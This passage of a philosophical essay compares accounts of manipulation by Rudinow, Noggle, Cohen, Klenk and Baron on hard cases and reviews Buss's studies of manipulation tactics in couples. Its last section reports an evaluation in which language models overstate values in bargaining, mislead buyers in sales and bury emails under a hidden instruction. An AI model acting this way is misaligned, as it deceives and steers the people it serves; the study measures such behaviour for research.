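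Barnhill's account also differs from Noggle's on one of her examples, which Klenk's 2021 paper on online manipulation quotes. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is dangerous and keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. He sincerely believes that she should feel extremely guilty. She does, and she cancels the trip. On Noggle's 1996 account, Mike isn't manipulating Janice, because he is trying to make her feel what he thinks she should feel. Barnhill treats it as a manipulative guilt trip that is easy to see.

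Her definition is explicitly a list. She adopts the three levers and adds another "or" about self-interest. Other philosophers have tried to replace the levers with the single idea of reasons. Claudia Mills suggested in 1995 that manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Noggle objected in *Manipulative Actions* that people who manipulate someone's desires or emotions often aren't trying to persuade that person of anything. Skinner's students, for example, gave him no reasons, good or bad, for lecturing from the hallway.

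Later accounts avoid this objection because they don't require the manipulator to offer reasons. Gorin proposed in 2018 that manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. His politician who quotes Scripture fits this definition because he would quote something else if that won more votes, whether or not it gave anyone a reason to vote for him.

Massimo Renzo (2025) defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with someone's attempt to respond adequately to her reasons for action, so that she falls short. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Renzo thinks manipulators use people's reasoning rather than bypass it, as Iago uses Othello's ability to draw conclusions from a handkerchief. The clause about wrong reasons also covers manipulation for someone's own good. If Irving invents a frightening story to stop Tonya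 from going back to an abusive partner, she does the right thing, but because of something that never happened.

An account based on reasons seems to improve on a list of levers, since a false belief, a misplaced fear and a lapse of self-control can all stop people from responding to their reasons. Noggle suggests that the Mistake Account could be put in these terms. But as he points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers distinguish objective, subjective, moral, prudential and several other kinds of reason, and these theorists need to say which they mean.

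Given what Bill had told her, Anne had every reason to buy the bike, but he interfered with her response to the real reasons. Suppose, then, that only real reasons count. Renzo can then explain what went wrong on Tuesday evening even if Ruth's original refusal was too strict, because she bought the phone to get some peace and not for Ben's good.

Ruth's calm decision on Sunday is harder to explain. Once Ben was prepared to nag for thirty days, she had a reason to give in, and she gave in for that reason. Pressure often works by creating reasons, and people who give in to it can be responding adequately to those reasons. Renzo could refuse to count reasons that the influencer created, but a shop that cuts its prices also creates a reason to buy there. He would have to separate acceptable from unacceptable ways of creating reasons, and Mandava and Millum had to rely on the word "illegitimately"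 to do that.

### Careless influence

Klenk thinks that these theories ask the wrong question about manipulators. They ask what the manipulator is trying to do to the target's mind, when he may not be trying to do anything in particular to it. In Klenk's 2021 paper, someone aims to manipulate another person if and only if he meets two conditions:

- He aims for her to do, think or feel something through some method.
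- He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The manipulator may know that his target has excellent reasons, but he still manipulates her if he would have used the same method whether or not it showed her those reasons. Klenk compares this to Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshitting. Unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

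This account covers Ben, who nags because nagging works. He doesn't care whether his mother gives in because she is worn down or because she decides that giving in is better than more nagging, so he is manipulating her either way. It also covers a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. He wants them to eat well and doesn't want them to make a mistake, but he doesn't choose the arrangement to show them why salad is worth eating.

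The drawback of Klenk's account is that it classifies much of ordinary life as manipulation. For example, a customer who smiles at a clerk to get better service usually doesn't care whether the smile reveals any reasons. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate their small children, but says this may be permissible because he doesn't treat manipulation as bad by definition. His account comes close to defining manipulation as any influence other than persuasion and coercion, a definition that seemed too broad from the start.

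It is also unclear how Klenk's account excludes coercion. Klenk says that coercers care a great deal about reasons, since a threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to comply. But Mark's threat to hurt himself also works only if Carola sees it as a reason to eat. If needing the victim to see a reason is enough for caring, Mark isn't careless, so he isn't a manipulator. If caring means wanting people to act on their reasons for its own sake, muggers don't care either, so they are manipulators. Klenk seems to use the first meaning for coercers and the second for people like Mark.

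*Interpersonal Manipulation* restates the account as two conditions that influencers should meet. The influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons, and the chosen method does reveal them. Violating either condition makes someone a manipulator, so this definition is itself disjunctive. The second condition creates a problem, because it makes a manipulator of a conscientious teacher whose explanation only confuses her pupils. She would have explained it differently if she had known, but her method didn't reveal any reasons. The 2021 version doesn't count her as a manipulator, because she didn't disregard anything.

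Both versions rely on the idea of revealing reasons. Klenk says that a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to act on them because she recognises them. Words, pictures and displays of emotion can all do this. He admits that the idea needs more work. Until someone does that work, "careless" names one attitude, but we don't know exactly what that attitude is towards.

Klenk's formula also covers only what manipulators do. In the chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he gives a separate account of being manipulated, on which behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. A technology can therefore manipulate people even if it has no intentions and can't be careless. This may be a sensible way to talk about technology, but manipulated people then share a quite different feature from the one manipulators share.

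### The vice of too much influence

In *Manipulativeness* (2003), Marcia Baron looks for the common feature in the manipulator's character. Following Aristotle, she treats many virtues as a mean between two vices, and she describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in influencing other people. A person with the opposite vice never offers useful advice, or lets a drunken guest drive home because he doesn't like to interfere. On this view, Iago's lies and Mark's threats are symptoms of the same fault. In 2014 Baron added that someone can be a manipulator without intending to lead anyone astray, if he aims to get another person to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. This is close to Klenk's view.

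The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that too much influence isn't always manipulation. A mugger goes too far in influencing people, and so does a man who keeps presenting sound arguments to a neighbour who has asked him to stop. Baron can reply that the vice concerns how much we try to influence people, and also how, when, whom and for what ends. But then people can show the vice in at least five ways, and we still need to know which are manipulative.

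This matters less if Baron's subject is manipulative people rather than manipulative acts. A jealous man might read his wife's letters, sulk at parties and pick fights with her colleagues. These acts have little in common except their source, but jealousy explains all three. Manipulativeness might explain flattery, lies and nagging in the same way, if people who use one of these tactics tend to use the others.

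## How the accounts handle hard cases

Rudinow, Cohen, Noggle and Klenk would all agree that Iago manipulates Othello, but they disagree about less dramatic people. For Rudinow, manipulators deceive or play on a supposed weakness. Cohen looks for some combination of ten criteria, Noggle for an induced mistake, and Klenk for carelessness about whether a method reveals reasons. Their accounts give different verdicts on seven cases, the first six of which Cohen discusses:

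- The camping trip. Your partner wants to take the family camping and you don't. While you are discussing it, your partner calls out to the children to ask who wants to go, and they cheer. You correctly judge that going is now better than disappointing them.
- The hurried friend. You are wavering between two options, although one is clearly best by your own standards and you will obviously choose it in the end. A friend is afraid you will miss your chance, so she prods you until you are anxious and irritated and shout that you'll take it.
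- Sincere flattery. A man needs help from a colleague who will do almost anything for people who praise her. He praises her often, but only for things he really admires.
- The curt lie. A passer-by asks whether this street leads to the market. Smith knows, but he is too grumpy to talk, so he says "No clue!"
- The interview. A candidate dresses smartly to make a good impression.
- The shoes. A rich man who likes toying with people offers you a million dollars for the shoes you are wearing.
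- The website. Software tries out several designs on visitors and keeps whichever one sells most. The winner exploits the visitors, though nobody meant it to.

In the table, "yes" means the case is manipulation on that account. "No verdict" means the account leaves the question open even if we know all the facts. Cohen's column mostly records his own judgements, because he has no fixed rule for deriving them from his criteria.

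| Case | Rudinow | Cohen | Mistake Account | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping trip | No verdict | Yes | No | Yes, if your partner didn't care whether asking revealed reasons |
| Hurried friend | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sincere flattery | Yes | Yes | Only if the praise leads her into a mistake | Yes |
| Curt lie | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interview | No verdict | Normally no | Only if the clothes mislead the employer | Yes |
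| Shoes | No verdict | Yes | No | No |
| Website | No | No verdict | No verdict | Yes, because of the designer |

Rudinow's account does not settle three cases because "supposed weakness" is ambiguous. In the first, your partner supposes that you hate to disappoint your children. This might count as a supposed weakness only if it really is a weakness, which most people would deny, or it might count as long as your partner regards it as one. On the second reading, a cynic who thinks kindness is weakness manipulates you, but someone who admires your kindness and uses it in the same way does not. The same problem arises for employers who like smart clothes and for people who would like a million dollars.

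### The camping trip

In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen (2023) takes this example from Anne Barnhill and uses it against Noggle's claim that manipulative pressure works through akrasia. You understand what your partner is doing, so you haven't been tricked. You aren't acting against your own judgement either, because you think you should go now that the children are excited. Cohen concludes that your partner has manipulated you by pressure without leading you into any mistake. Cohen adds that you and your partner had agreed to decide about trips between yourselves, which rules out the reply that your partner was only consulting people who had a say.

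Noggle could answer that you made a less obvious mistake. Perhaps the children would have forgotten about camping by dinner time, or you could have told them you would decide tomorrow. Real parents often overlook such things, but in the example you judged correctly, so Noggle can't answer it by imagining a parent who judged badly. The mistake would also have to explain why the tactic worked. If you would still have agreed to go after noticing it, your partner didn't influence you through that mistake.

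Another reply is that your partner changed your options and left your mind alone. Noggle took this view in *Manipulative Actions*, where he set aside cases in which someone alters the victim's circumstances rather than the victim. Ordinary English gives this view some support, since we might say your partner manipulated the situation. Cohen objects that we would also say your partner manipulated you, and that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of influence. He adds that most recent discussions of manipulation are about nudges, which work by changing people's circumstances. Noggle later argued that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria can be manipulative.

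Noggle can still distinguish the cafeteria from the camping trip by what happens in the target's mind. He thinks the cafeteria gets diners to respond to something unimportant, where the salad is. The children's excitement is important, and you are right to respond to it. Cohen doubts that the diners make a mistake either. Nobody can attend to everything, and on a short lunch break it may be sensible to take the salad in front of you. If he is right, the Mistake Account covers neither case. Even if Noggle is right about the diners, he still has to explain what your partner did. Calling it manipulation in a second sense would concede that the word covers two things, as pluralists believe.

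Noggle's remaining option is to deny that it was manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a well-supported theory may change our judgements about some tactics. Noggle could say that your partner ambushed you and broke an agreement, and that these complaints are serious enough without adding manipulation. His denial would be more convincing if he could also explain why the case looks like manipulation. He might suggest that parents in this position usually give in against their better judgement, and that readers imagine this happening even though the example excludes it. Researchers could test this by asking readers whether the parent made the right decision.

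Klenk's account handles this case rather well. You learn something relevant from the cheering, that the children would love to go. If your partner asked them to find this out, asking was not careless. But if your partner would have used any trick that worked, you have grounds for complaint even though this one happened to be informative.

### The hurried friend

Cohen's other counterexample to the unified account is weaker. In it, a friend prods you into choosing the option that is best by your own standards, so you make no mistake in choosing it. Cohen thinks the friend has still manipulated you, because she got her way by making you anxious rather than by giving you reasons.

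Noggle described manipulation in 2021 as a way of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. In one hard case, a friend prods you into choosing an option today that you were always going to choose eventually. Whether this fits Noggle's description depends on whether the timing counts as part of what you did. You would have chosen the option anyway, which suggests that your friend didn't manipulate you. But you weren't inclined to choose it today, which is what your friend was prodding you to do.

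Noggle could also look for a mistake in how you chose. You shouted "Okay!" to make the prodding stop, when you should have chosen the option because it was best. Renzo would say that your friend got you to do the right thing for the wrong reason, and Noggle could agree. But you were already making a mistake, because you had good reasons to choose and kept failing to act on them. Your friend made your anxiety less appropriate but your conduct more appropriate, and it isn't obvious how to add these effects together.

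Noggle would give up little by saying that she hurried you, or even bullied you, without manipulating you. She was open about wanting you to decide, she did it for your sake, and she had no grand plan. Even by Cohen's own criteria, she is fairly unlike a typical manipulator.

### Praise, clothes and a million dollars

The man who flatters his colleague says nothing false, and it is appropriate for her to be pleased. If she helps him because she likes working with people who appreciate her, it is hard to find a mistake. If she drops her own urgent work for him while thinking that she shouldn't, she acts akratically. Cohen describes her as bending over backwards for flatterers, which suggests that she often goes too far. So the example may not be a counterexample to the Mistake Account. But the man's plan and words are the same however much she helps him, and it seems odd that the amount of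 help should determine whether he manipulates her.

Cohen has a similar example in which Dan feels lazy and gets John to solve a mathematics problem for him. Dan says that he finds the problem a bit too difficult and that John will solve it in no time. The tactic works even though John knows he is vulnerable to it. Cohen offers this as manipulation that hides nothing. But if Dan could have solved the problem with a little effort, his claim that it was too difficult was false. The sincere flatterer is therefore a better example of manipulation without deception.

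The interview is a problem for Klenk, just as the smile at the clerk was. A candidate who wears a suit wants the employer to like her, and she probably doesn't care whether the suit reveals any reason to hire her, so she is a manipulator on his account.

The Mistake Account gives a better answer, but the answer depends on what the employer concludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone's clothes on one occasion are little evidence of what she is usually like. An employer who sees the suit and concludes that she is well organised has made a mistake. But employers know that people dress up for interviews, and one who concludes only that she understands the custom and wants the job is probably right.

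Cohen thinks Noggle is inconsistent. Noggle doubts that dressing up is manipulation, but an employer who warms to a suit responds to something unimportant just as much as a diner who takes the nearest salad. Cohen thinks the cases differ because everyone expects candidates to dress up, and what counts as acceptable influence depends on such customs. Noggle could reply that customs matter only because they help people avoid mistakes. Employers can allow for the suit because they know the custom, while diners seldom know why the salad is at the front. This doesn't fully answer Cohen, because an employer might know the custom and still be too impressed by the suit.

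Cohen's own judgement about the shoes is doubtful. The offer is real and you would be sensible to accept it. The rich man also needs you to see that a million dollars is a good reason to hand over your shoes, so he isn't careless in the sense Klenk uses to distinguish manipulation from coercion. If a museum made the same offer because a famous runner had once worn the shoes, it would be equally hard to refuse, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation. The rich man differs only in that he is amusing himself at your expense, which is insulting but may be nothing more. Cohen's point that pressure alone doesn't make an influence coercive holds whether or not the offer is manipulative.

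### The curt lie

On all the accounts except Cohen's, Smith manipulates the passer-by. Cohen disagrees because Smith takes no interest in how the passer-by's mind works. In his 2023 paper he compares a lie like this to turning someone's head so that she can't see something, which is closer to coercion. He admits that the argument isn't decisive, since nobody has yet established what manipulation requires.

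On this view, misleading people with the truth is often more manipulative than lying to them. In another of Cohen's examples, someone asks whether Nicky is at home. You reply, truthfully, that she isn't home on Wednesdays. It isn't Wednesday, but you know they think it is. Unlike Smith, you have to work out what the other person will infer. Rudinow and Noggle would count both cases as manipulation and have no obvious reason to treat one as a better example than the other.

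They could reply that "manipulation" sounds wrong for Smith only because "lie" is a more exact word. Describing a square window as rectangular would also be strange, but it would be true. Cohen lends this reply some support when he says that if all our examples were like Smith's, we would have no use for the word "manipulation", because "lying" would already cover them. But a word can be true of something without being useful for describing it. A survey should therefore ask people whether it is false that Smith manipulated the passer-by, and not just whether they would put it that way themselves.

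### A website that nobody meant to be manipulative

Cardiff University's post *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) uses the website case to argue against theories on which manipulation requires a bad intention. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compares the results. The design writer Harry Brignull has described how software can run these tests and install the winner without anyone checking it. So a designer who only wanted a "good" website may end up with dark patterns, which are design features that steer users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

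Suppose a travel site's software varies the size and colour of its buttons. Sales are highest when the link for declining insurance is small and pale grey, because many people don't notice it and buy insurance they don't want. On Rudinow's definition, nobody has attempted to manipulate them, since nobody has tried to deceive them or play on a weakness. If the designer later learns why the grey link sells so much insurance and decides to keep it, he starts to fit the definition, although customers still see the same page.

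Noggle's earlier definitions, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* classes as influencer-centred, also exclude the website, because nobody intended to lead the customers astray. But his later formula, influence that operates by inducing a mistake, seems to fit the grey link. Whether the link counts as manipulation under that formula depends on whether this sort of influence requires an intention.

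Cohen's account also doesn't settle the case. The page meets several of his criteria, since it exploits people's inattention, isn't transparent and gets them to buy something they don't want. But he also holds that manipulation has to be at least partly intentional, and it isn't clear that the designer's intention to sell more is enough.

Klenk can explain more directly what went wrong. The designer told the software to increase sales without considering whether the winning page would show customers any reason to buy. This makes the designer careless in Klenk's sense, but if another program had set up the test, there might be nobody to call careless.

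Jessica Pepp and her co-authors set out three ways of thinking about manipulation by machines, from advertising algorithms to hypothetical superintelligent systems:

- The conservative view makes a small change to an existing theory of manipulation so that it covers machines. One could replace the manipulator's intention with the function of the design, for instance, and say that the grey link is there because it gets people to overlook it.
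- On the dismissive view, it doesn't matter much whether machines literally manipulate people, as long as describing them in this way helps us to make sense of our dealings with them. We already say that a chess program wants to trade queens, and this helps us to play against it whether or not it wants anything.
- The ameliorative view recommends changing our concept of manipulation so that it is more useful for understanding what machines do.

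They tentatively favour the ameliorative view. If we adopt it, the website no longer tests whether a theory fits our existing concept. A consumer agency might want a concept that covers the grey link whatever anyone intended, since customers lose the same money either way. A court deciding whether to punish the designer might prefer a concept that requires intention. The post from Cardiff University argues for a single criterion partly on practical grounds, because the items on a list can give designers conflicting instructions. For example, being open about an influence may conflict with preventing harm. But a single criterion wouldn't remove this conflict if openness and preventing harm both matter.

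### Fitting the cases we already have

Cohen says that he and nearly everyone else who writes about manipulation look for an analysis that fits the cases we intuitively recognise. A theory that fits none of these cases must be wrong, but it is less clear how strongly fitting all of them supports a theory.

Someone could define manipulation as asking the children about camping in front of a reluctant partner, or hurrying an indecisive friend, or sincerely flattering a colleague, and so on. This definition would match all our judgements about the seven cases, but only because its author knew the judgements in advance. Seven yes-or-no judgements can come out in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and a list with one item for each "yes" can match any of them, so the match is no evidence about what manipulation is.

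A cluster account can be almost as flexible if its author can choose the weights after seeing the cases. Suppose each of the seven cases met one criterion that none of the others met. We could give one point to the unique criterion of each case we wanted to include, give zero to all the other criteria, and require one point for manipulation. This could also produce any of the 128 results. The real cases have more in common, so weights alone might not be enough. But Cohen also lets his criteria interact and relies on perception to determine which combinations count, so his account's agreement with his own judgements in the table does little to support it.

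Statisticians call this problem overfitting. A curve that passes through every point on a graph usually follows random errors in the measurements, so it predicts new points badly. A smoother curve that misses a few points may predict better. Our judgements about cases probably contain errors too, so a theory that matches every judgement of a single philosopher has probably matched some of his errors. For example, readers might judge the camping trip differently if they had just read about Iago, or if the children's reaction had been described as a shrug rather than a cheer.

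Rudinow's short list is much less open to this charge. It has two items, and he can't exclude the curt lie without giving up one of them. Noggle's account also risks counterexamples, which is why the camping trip is a problem for it. But a unified account can overfit too. If Noggle answered every counterexample by finding a new kind of mistake, he would in effect be adding items to a list, even though he called them all "mistakes". "Weakness" and "revealing reasons" can be stretched in the same way.

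Simplicity doesn't settle whether manipulation is one thing or many. The theory that jade is one mineral was simpler than the theory that it is two, but it was false. A single condition counts in a theory's favour only if the condition means the same thing in every case and also works for cases the theorist didn't have in mind.

### New cases

The website is a fairer test of Rudinow's account than of Klenk's, because Rudinow wrote in 1978, long before anyone ran automated tests on websites, and Klenk developed his account partly to deal with online influence. The camping trip is also a fairer test of Noggle's 1996 account than of Cohen's, because Noggle's came before Barnhill's paper and Cohen's came after it.

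Cohen's example of a shrewd beggar offers a way to test three of the accounts against one another. The beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money. The father would have walked past him in the street, but now his hand is in his pocket, he is about to spend money on luxuries, and his children are watching. He often gives to charity and wants to set a good example, so he gives the beggar something. Cohen thinks the beggar manipulates the father without causing him to make a mistake.

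Researchers could tell one group of people this story and tell another group that the beggar just happened to be in the shop. The father thinks the same things and gives the same amount in both versions. If people are much more likely to call the planned request manipulation, the Mistake Account can't easily explain why. Cohen can, because several of his criteria concern planning and getting into the target's head. Klenk can too, as long as the beggar who planned the request cared only about what would work. Researchers could also compare two stories in which the beggar plans the request, but the father gives more than he thinks he should in only one of them. If this difference changed people's judgements and planning did not, that would support Noggle.

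Researchers could separate Cohen's account from Klenk's by varying the customs around job interviews. Suppose everyone in one town goes to interviews in working clothes, but a candidate wears a suit to impress the employer. She is no more careless about reasons than someone who does the same in a town where everyone wears suits, so Klenk's account would treat the two alike. But her employer doesn't expect this kind of influence, so by Cohen's criteria she is closer to being a manipulator.

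Cases written by people with no theory to defend would also help. In another of Cohen's stories, Michael advises Rachel to take a master's degree, which is excellent advice that he plans to follow himself. But he knows that she has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm. Cohen says that Michael is acting manipulatively. On Klenk's account he probably isn't, since he wants Rachel to see the reasons, and on Noggle's Mistake Account he seems to be preventing a mistake. Many people might side with Noggle and Klenk and call Michael tactful. Cohen invented the story as a counterexample to Gorin's definition, and a philosopher who needs a counterexample may find it more convincing than other people do.

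### Borderline cases and disagreement

Any account that uses a vague word allows for borderline cases, so allowing for them is no great advantage. With a useful account, we could also work out which cases are borderline and what would make them clearer. On the Mistake Account, sincere flattery is borderline if it is unclear whether the colleague helps too much, and it becomes clearer when we learn what she gave up. On Cohen's account, it could also become clearer if we learned more about the flatterer, for instance that he keeps a notebook of compliments that have worked. The notebook makes him seem more manipulative, even if the colleague does what she would have done without it. This favours Cohen, although he can't say how much difference each criterion makes.

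The Mistake Account better explains some disagreements about whether something is manipulative. Suppose two voters hear a frightening speech about crime, and one thinks the fear is justified while the other thinks it is exaggerated. Noggle would expect the second voter to be more likely to call the speech manipulative, and the two to agree more if they accepted the same crime figures. Cohen can say that they perceive the speech differently, but we can't predict from this which voter will complain or what might change her mind.

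The camping trip produces a different kind of disagreement, in which two people agree that you were right to give in but disagree about whether your partner manipulated you. On the Mistake Account, they should have nothing left to disagree about. On Cohen's account, one may be thinking of the ambush and the other of how openly your partner did it. His theory realistically predicts some disagreement, but this also makes it harder to refute, because he can count anyone who rejects one of his examples as part of that disagreement. The theory would be easier to test if he said in advance which examples were paradigms.

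People may also disagree because some of them take "manipulative" as a criticism. Cohen thinks manipulation often does good as a "social lubricant", so he can call the hurried friend manipulative without criticising her. Someone who thinks manipulators always do something wrong will hesitate to call her one, even if he agrees with Cohen about what she did and why. Researchers could ask people separately whether she acted wrongly, and tell them that manipulation can be harmless. If people then stopped disagreeing about her, their earlier disagreement would be no reason to prefer one account of manipulation to another.

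## Evidence on whether manipulative tactics go together

Philosophers mostly test accounts of manipulation on imagined cases, but some accounts also have implications for how people behave. If Marcia Baron is right that manipulativeness is a vice, people who flatter to get their way should be more likely to lie and nag. Researchers can check this by measuring how often people use each tactic and whether using one correlates with using the others.

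### Common causes and added-up scores

A questionnaire might ask people how often they use each of ten manipulative tactics and add up the answers. The meaning of the total depends on how the tactics are related to what it is supposed to measure.

In a reflective measure, the items are effects of a common cause. Anxiety makes people worry, sleep badly and sweat before exams, so people who report one of these tend to report the others. Psychologists express this as a correlation, which is 1 if two things rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they show no such relation, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. In the simplest model, the correlation between two items is the product of their correlations with the common cause:

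r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

If worrying and sleeping badly each correlate at 0.7 with anxiety, they should correlate at 0.49 with each other. If they don't correlate at all, at least one of them is a poor indicator of anxiety.

In a formative measure, the items together make up what is being measured and need not have a common cause. For example, researchers often calculate social status from income and education. A pay rise increases someone's status without giving her more education, and the index would still make sense in a country where the rich were no better educated than the poor. But the choice of items matters more than it does when the items share a cause. An anxiety test without its question about sleep still measures roughly the same thing, whereas an index of status without education measures something else.

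If Baron is right, a manipulativeness questionnaire should be reflective, meaning that its items correlate because they share an underlying cause. The causal version of the cluster account also predicts correlations, but between features of acts, so hidden influence should also tend to be planned and selfish. A pluralist would expect tactics to go together only where they share a mechanism. Rudinow's definition implies nothing about whether tactics go together, because it counts both deception and playing on a weakness as manipulation whether or not the same people do both.

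Noggle's Mistake Account treats manipulation as one thing, but it doesn't imply that people who use one tactic will use the rest. Similarly, someone who sabotages factories by cutting belts may know nothing about sabotaging computer code. Noggle's account is about the targets of manipulation, so evidence that the same defence protects people against both trickery and pressure would support it better than evidence that manipulators use both.

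Correlations between tactics cannot settle what the word "manipulation" means. Burglary and embezzlement are both theft because both involve taking what belongs to others, even if different people tend to commit them. People who smoke also tend to drink, but smoking and drinking are still different activities. Correlations can show whether tactics have a common cause, which is still worth knowing.

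### Fifty-nine couples

In *Tactics of Manipulation*, Buss, Gomes and colleagues (1987) asked 67 students what they did to get a romantic partner to do something or stop doing something. They used the answers to list 35 acts, such as complimenting the partner, pouting and yelling. They then recruited 59 student couples who had been dating for at least six months. Each person rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to do each act, and how likely their partner was to do it.

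The researchers used factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of items that rise and fall together. They found six groups, which they named charm, silent treatment, coercion (demands, yelling and threats), reason, regression (pouting and sulking) and debasement (lowering oneself to get one's way). They had chosen the 35 acts to fit five categories, so it is not very surprising that all five reappeared. Their version of the method also forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so finding six factors doesn't show that there are six independent tactics.

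The more useful result comes from a later step, in which they added up each person's answers for each tactic and correlated the totals. These are the correlations for five of the tactics, from people's ratings of how they get a partner to do something:

| | Silent treatment | Coercion | Regression | Charm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 0.56 | | | |
| Regression | 0.52 | 0.53 | | |
| Charm | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.26 | |
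| Reason | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, so people who use one tactic a lot tend to use the others a lot. But a single common cause doesn't fit the numbers well. If there were one, any two tactics would correlate at the product of their correlations with that cause. The three unpleasant tactics (sulking, shouting and going silent) correlate with one another at about 0.54, so each should correlate with the cause at about 0.73. Charm correlates with those three at 0.32 on average, so its correlation with the cause should be about 0.32 / 0.73 = 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.25 for reason. Charm and reason should then correlate at 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.11, but they correlate at 0.40. The partners' ratings show a similar mismatch, with 0.08 expected and 0.29 found. The unpleasant tactics therefore seem to have a different cause from charm and reason.

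Some of this could come from how people fill in forms, since a person who tends to circle high numbers will seem to use every tactic. Buss and colleagues therefore also compared people's reports about themselves with their partners' reports about them. The correlations were a little lower but still mostly positive. They also rescored each person's answers relative to that person's own average, and no clear factors emerged. This casts some doubt on the six tactics, although the rescoring removes real differences in how much people manipulate as well as differences in how they fill in forms.

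In this study, the researchers define "manipulation" as any tactic that people intentionally use to influence or change their surroundings, and say that it need not involve bad intent. The most common tactic was reason, which includes explaining why you want something and simply asking for it. It averaged about 5.3 on the seven-point scale, while no other tactic averaged much above 3. Most philosophers would say that people who use reason in this way aren't manipulating anyone. Because the definition includes it, though, reason can serve as a comparison. The unpleasant tactics go together much more closely than any of them goes with reason. Charm, which philosophers often list as manipulation, falls in between.

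The main gap is that none of the 35 acts is a lie, so the study can't show whether people who use pressure also use trickery, which is what we would most like to know. It can show whether people who sulk also shout, but both are forms of pressure.

A common cause could also be the relationship rather than a trait of the person. People who used more of these tactics also received more of them from their partners, and interviewers who didn't know anyone's scores judged such couples to be less well matched. Perhaps a bad relationship makes people both sulk and shout, when they would do neither to a friend. There is also some evidence for traits, since people who described themselves as calculating tended to score higher on the whole list, by both their own and their partners' reports. But neurotic people were more likely to sulk and go silent, while quarrelsome people were more likely to coerce,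 so more than one trait seems to be involved.

### Lies, threats and the word itself

Buss extended the work to friends and parents in *Manipulation in close relationships* (1992). He found the original six tactics again and six more, including paying people, appealing to their sense of responsibility, and comparing them with others. One of the new tactics, which he called "hardball", combines threats, lies and violence, so when lying did appear, it was grouped with the harshest kinds of pressure rather than with charm.

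This is the best evidence in these studies that trickery and pressure go together, but it isn't very strong. People are ashamed of lying, threatening and hitting, so someone frank enough to admit to one may admit to the others. The personality results also count against manipulation being a single vice. Disagreeable people coerced more, emotionally unstable people sulked more, and conscientious people reasoned more.

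The names of the factors don't tell us what manipulation is, because researchers have used the word both broadly and narrowly. In *Tactics as Units of Analysis in Personality Psychology*, Kyl-Heku and Buss (1996) sorted 26 tactics for gaining status into five factors and called one of them "manipulation". In 1987, Buss had used the same word for every tactic on his list, including asking nicely, rather than for one group of them.

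All these studies also depend on what people notice and are willing to report. Orina, Wood and Simpson (2002) warn that many people may be unable to report accurately which influence strategies they use. In the 1987 study, self-ratings correlated with partners' ratings at only 0.42 on average for getting a partner to do something, and 0.25 for getting a partner to stop. Buss and colleagues point out that partners may not notice effective tactics. This is a particular problem for trickery, because a skilled liar could score low on both the self-rating and the partner's rating.

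### Six language models in six tasks

With language models, researchers can record what happens and don't have to ask. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, put six models through 13,590 scenarios. They borrow their definition from Google DeepMind's 2026 evaluation, and count as manipulation any influence that undermines informed decisions by distorting, withholding or structuring information. This is trickery under another name, and it leaves out nagging and sulking. The scenarios come from six environments:

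- Bargaining. Two copies of a model split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. A copy manipulates if it overstates its true value by more than 10 percent.
- Debate. A model argues the false side of a factual question. The measure is how often it moves the average belief of three juror models by at least 10 points.
- Village Commons. In each of eight rounds, six agents get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The measure is the share that the tested model keeps back.
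- Sales. A model answers a buyer's five questions about a product. The measure is the share of misleading or false answers.
- Committee. A model with a private tie to one candidate rates four of them. The measure is how far it favours that candidate over comparable ones.
- Inbox Triage. A model sorts 20 emails for a manager, under a hidden instruction to play down one topic. The measure is how much more often it buries important emails on that topic than on others.

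In each environment the researchers varied three things, which they call axes. The framing had five levels, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. The incentive had three levels, from none to high. The difficulty, meaning how hard it would be for the model to get its way, also had three levels. In Sales, for example, the product could be good, flawed or badly defective.

They then ranked the six models by how much each manipulated when it had permission, and compared the rankings across the first five environments. The Spearman correlations for the ten pairs of environments averaged 0.055, and four were negative. The model that manipulated most in Debate manipulated least in Sales. Zaman and colleagues conclude that manipulation is not a stable trait of a model.

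That conclusion is plausible, but six models are very few. A correlation between two rankings of six must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none here exceeded 0.55. If all five rankings were random, the average of the ten correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.14. The observed average of 0.055 is therefore what we would expect if there were no common trait, but a weak trait could easily produce it too. A strong trait that showed up in all five environments would be much less likely to produce an average this low.

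The measures may also be too different to correlate, even if models have a general tendency to manipulate. The Debate score depends on how good a model is at persuading jurors as well as on how willing it is to mislead them. A model that keeps its tokens in Village Commons is being selfish, but it may not be influencing anyone. The Committee score comes from a private rating that the model gives before any discussion, and so before it has influenced anyone.

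This makes it hard to compare the models with Buss's couples. Tactics are more likely to appear to go together when people answer similar questions about one partner, as the couples did, than when models do six different jobs with six different scores. A fairer comparison would count several tactics within one task, such as how often each model flatters, exaggerates and conceals defects in Sales.

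### Assertions and commitments

The factors that change a model's behaviour do differ between two groups of environments. Zaman and colleagues base the groups on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between assertives, which commit the speaker to something being true, and commissives, which commit the speaker to doing something. They class Debate, Sales and Committee as tasks in which models manipulate through assertions, and Bargaining and Village Commons as tasks in which models use commitments or actions. Difficulty had the largest effect in the first group but hardly mattered in the second, where models responded mainly to framing or incentives.

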